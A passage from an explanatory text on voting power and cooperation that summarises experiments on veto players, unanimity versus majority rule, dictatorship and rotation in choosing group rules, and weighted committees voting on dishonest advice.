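When costs were equal, veto players contributed about 80% of the time and tie-breakers almost as often, both significantly more often than ordinary players. When contributing cost them three times as much, veto players hardly changed their behaviour, but tie-breakers contributed less often than ordinary players.

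In every unequal game, the powerful player earned significantly less than the others. When costs were unequal, this was mostly because contributing cost the powerful player more, but they could have earned as much as the others by contributing less often and did not. When costs were equal, having a powerful player made the group better off on average than in the equal game, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

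Bolle and Otto compared the results with four predictions: the equilibrium that is best for everyone, the one with the smallest differences in income, one that allows for random mistakes, and one in which the powerful player always pays. None fitted well, but the last came closest. They interpret this as a sense of responsibility that comes with power.

Self-interest could produce much of the same behaviour. With equal costs, a selfish veto player should contribute if each of the others does so more than about 43% of the time. A selfish tie-breaker should contribute if the others do so between 16% and 84% of the time. The tie-breakers' response to higher costs also suggests their sense of responsibility had limits. Veto players had less choice, because they could not expect the others to complete the project without them.

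Players were more likely to contribute if they had been decisive in the previous round, even though they were now in a different group. Contributions still declined over the eight rounds.

The powerful members could not charge the others for their help. If the group could have negotiated payments beforehand, a veto player might have demanded compensation, as veto players do when they bargain over a fixed prize. Bolle and Otto therefore do not expect powerful members to be worse off in every kind of common project.

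### When everyone has a veto

A veto can also apply to how much members contribute. Sauermann and Glassmann (2014), in *Restraining free-riders*, gave every group member this kind of veto and found lower contributions.

Their experiment at the University of Cologne had no threshold. Four participants each received 20 points per round and decided how many to put into a common project. Each participant earned half a point for every point in the project, so contributing a point reduced the contributor's own earnings by half a point but raised the group's total by one. Each participant earned 20 points if nobody contributed and 40 if everyone contributed everything.

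In one version, the four players were individuals. In two others, each player was a group of three people who voted on a joint contribution, either by majority or by unanimity. They repeated the vote until enough of them chose the same number. Each member received the full amount the group earned, so they had nothing to divide. The experiment had 344 participants and lasted 15 rounds.

| | Individuals | Majority groups | Unanimity groups |
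|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution (of 20) | 13.19 | 12.79 | 10.41 |
| Average in the first 12 rounds | 14.66 | 14.33 | 11.48 |
| Decisions to contribute all 20 points | 49% | 40% | 25% |
| Average number of ballots | – | 1.73 | 5.69 |

The evidence for a difference between the two voting rules is suggestive but not strong. Over all 15 rounds, a gap as large as the one between majority and unanimity groups would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The figure is 9% for the first 12 rounds, before contributions collapsed in all three versions as the end approached.

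In the first round, unanimity groups contributed 16.40 points, almost as much as majority groups and more than individuals, but their contributions then fell faster.

The votes inside the groups may explain this. Under majority rule, a group's contribution depended mainly on the median of its three members' first votes. The member who wanted to give least had no significant influence, because the other two could agree without them. Under unanimity, the median vote still mattered most, but the lowest vote had more than twice as much influence as the highest.

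A unanimity rule gives all three members the same veto, so the rule alone cannot explain this imbalance. Sauermann and Glassmann attribute it to personality, citing research in which less cooperative people also tend to be more stubborn. But they did not measure their participants' stubbornness, so their explanation is based on how the votes changed.

Small differences in contributions could also grow from round to round. Groups saw what the others had contributed, and those facing a low contributor gave less in the next round, so one stubborn member could reduce contributions well beyond their own group.

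In another experiment that Sauermann and Glassmann discuss, by Gillet and colleagues, groups shared a resource that they could exhaust. Majority groups depleted it faster than individuals did, while unanimity groups became more competitive than individuals only as the game was repeated. Unanimity is therefore not always the less cooperative rule.

### Why one veto and many vetoes can have opposite effects

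The effect of a veto depends on what happens after a member refuses. In Bolle and Otto's veto game, the project failed if the veto player did not pay, so the veto player lost the benefit too. In Cologne, a member who rejected a high contribution caused another ballot but did not end the project, so the member could hold out until the others accepted a lower figure.

The number of vetoes also matters. A single veto player knows that nobody else can take their place. When every member can block the group's decision, a stubborn member can pull the result towards their own preference. In Cologne, the members who wanted to give least did this more successfully than those who wanted to give most.

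Universal vetoes would work differently if they applied to the project itself. Suppose the project in the first example needed payments from all three members. None could free-ride, and each would gain 0.64 if all paid. But paying would be worthwhile only if the chance that both other members paid was at least 0.36. Because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, each member would have to expect each of the others to pay at least 60% of the time.

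Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. The players have no conflict of interest, but the project can still fail if they do not trust one another. The Cologne game kept the incentive to free-ride and added a veto over the group's attempts to resist free-riding.

### Majority rule, dictatorship and rotation

Groups can also vote on the rules under which their members contribute. Liu and van der Heijden (2019), in *Majority rule or dictatorship?*, expected people to cooperate more under rules they had chosen democratically. They call this possible effect a "democracy premium".

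At Tilburg University, 114 participants played in fixed groups of three for 18 rounds. As in Cologne, each had 20 points per round, and every point contributed paid half a point to each member. Every three rounds, a group could adopt any combination of three additional rules:

- *Communication* let members send simple proposals to one another before they contributed.
- *Reputation* let members follow what each of the others had contributed over the three rounds.
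- *Punishment* let members pay to reduce the earnings of anyone who had contributed less than they had.

Each rule cost the group 3 points per round, and messages and punishments cost extra. Some groups chose their rules by majority vote. In others, one randomly selected member made all six choices as a fixed dictator. In the rest, the three members took turns, and each chose twice. All members decided their own contributions, even under a dictator.

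| How the group chose its rules | Average contribution per round (of 60) | Cost of the rules and punishments | Group's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 42.0 | 4.5 | 76.5 |
| Fixed dictator | 49.7 | 2.9 | 81.9 |
| Rotating dictator | 41.3 | 6.6 | 74.1 |

Groups with a fixed dictator earned significantly more than those with rotating dictators. They also earned more than groups that used majority rule, but this difference could be due to chance. The experiment found no evidence of a democracy premium, but it also did not establish that dictatorship is better than majority rule.

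Rotating dictators changed the rules much more often. To test whether the procedure itself was responsible, Liu and van der Heijden calculated what each procedure would have produced from the individual choices in the majority groups. Rotation would again have led to more changes than either of the other procedures, as one would expect when members with different preferences take turns deciding.

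Seven of the 12 groups with a fixed dictator stopped using any additional rules after the second choice, which saved them money. Fixed dictators contributed about as much as the other members, so they did not lead by example.

The first-round messages may partly explain the higher contributions. Sixteen of the 19 contribution proposals in groups with a fixed dictator were for the full 20 points, compared with 12 of 20 in groups with rotating dictators. It is unclear why members of rotating groups proposed less, and these comparisons involve only eight or nine groups of each kind.

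Over the whole game, rotation gives everyone equal power, while a fixed dictator leaves the other two as dummies, with no say over the rules. The dummies still contributed generously, so their lack of power evidently did not make them unwilling to cooperate, at least when the dictator shared their interest in high contributions.

### Voting for a profitable wrong

Members may also cooperate to harm someone outside the group. A company's board might vote to mislead customers about a dangerous product, for example. Every director benefits from the profit, but those who voted "yes" may feel guilty. Each director would then prefer to vote "no" while the others pass the proposal. In *Costly Voting in Weighted Committees*, Maaser and Stratmann (2021) treat a "yes" vote as a contribution to a threshold public good, with guilt as the burden of contributing.

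In their model, every committee member gains v if a proposal passes. Members who voted for it then bear a moral cost, which differs from person to person and is unrelated to their voting weight. Nobody bears a cost if the proposal fails. No member has a veto.

A member should vote "yes" if their moral cost is below a certain cutoff:

cutoff = v × (probability of being decisive) / (probability that the proposal passes if the member votes "yes").

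The fraction is the chance that a member who votes for a successful proposal was needed to pass it. It closely resembles Coleman's power to prevent action. If the proposal would probably pass anyway, voting "yes" makes a member feel guilty but does little to help it pass, so only members with very low moral costs should do so. Members with more votes are needed more often, so they should accept a higher moral cost. Under unanimity the fraction would be 1 for everyone, which again removes the incentive to free-ride.

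An earlier paper, *Moral Cost, Commitment, and Committee Size* (Huck and Konrad, 2005), models a committee of equal members that has promised not to seize an investor's profits. The committee would gain by breaking the promise, but each member who votes to break it bears a small moral cost. If the committee is large enough, it keeps its promise in the equilibrium where all members behave alike.

Maaser and Stratmann calculate the cutoffs for three five-member committees. They assume a gain of 0.95 and moral costs spread evenly between −0.05 and 1, where a negative cost means a member enjoys the wrongdoing.

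| Committee | Member | Banzhaf measure | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | one vote | 0.375 | 0.48 |
| [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] | two votes | 0.500 | 0.94 |
| | one vote | 0.250 | 0.02 |
| [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] | three votes | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| | one vote | 0.125 | 0.29 |

In the second committee, the two strongest members can pass the proposal together, so the other three can leave it to them. With these cutoffs, the proposal would pass about 50% of the time in the equal committee, 88% in the second and 74% in the third. The paper gives 30%, 53% and 58%, which do not follow from its cutoffs. By either set of figures, the equal committee should be the least likely to do wrong.

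### Deceiving a sixth person

Maaser and Stratmann tested the model with 120 students at George Mason University. In each of 30 rounds, a committee of five advised a sixth person, the receiver, who chose between two projects without knowing what either would pay. In most rounds, one project paid 16 experimental dollars to a randomly chosen committee member and 4 to the receiver, while the other paid 4 to the member and 16 to the receiver. The committee voted secretly on which project to recommend as better for the receiver.

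A dishonest recommendation was therefore profitable if the receiver believed it, and receivers followed the advice 80% of the time. The groups changed every round and the committees used all three voting rules, so the same person voted with different amounts of power.

People were 8.6 percentage points more likely to vote for the dishonest message when they had two votes than when they had one in the same committee. With three votes, the difference was 5.9 points. A few participants seemed to expect the receiver to do the opposite of what the committee advised, which would make the honest message the deceptive one. When Maaser and Stratmann gave more weight to participants who expected the receiver to follow the advice, the differences rose to 11.3 and 6.9 points.

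The effect is consistent with the model but much smaller than the gaps between the cutoffs. It also did not rise in step with the Banzhaf measure, under which the member with three votes had a greater advantage in power than those with two. But the estimates of the two effects are too imprecise to conclude that one is larger.

The prediction failed for whole committees. The equal committees sent the most dishonest messages, although the differences between committees were not statistically significant. The second column below is calculated from the paper's counts of how many members supported each message. The last column shows what would happen if each member independently voted dishonestly 72% of the time.

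| Votes in the committee | Dishonest individual votes | Dishonest messages | Dishonest messages if everyone voted dishonestly 72% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 72% | 85% | 86% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 68% | 76% | 79% |

Maaser and Stratmann suggest that members of an equal committee find it easier to share the guilt. Their model assumes that moral costs do not depend on a member's role, but they note that people with more votes may feel more responsible for the result. If so, moral costs rise with power, and the model no longer implies that powerful members will be more willing to vote for wrongdoing or that unequal committees will do more of it.

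The last column offers a simpler explanation for most of the ranking. When most people are inclined to be dishonest, a committee with equal votes almost always has a dishonest majority. A member with three votes needs only one ally to send an honest message, which is how 28 of the 48 honest messages in those committees came about. Unequal power can therefore make a committee more honest even if it makes the powerful member slightly less honest.

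Other evidence does support the idea of shared guilt. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) let groups of three vote on a moral transgression and varied how many votes it needed. The more votes it needed, the more often people voted for it. Free-riding could explain part of this, because members can rely less on others when more votes are needed. But the pattern remained when Feess and colleagues considered only votes that decided the result, where free-riding was impossible. Requiring everyone's consent lets any member block a transgression, but it may also make each member more willing to approve it.
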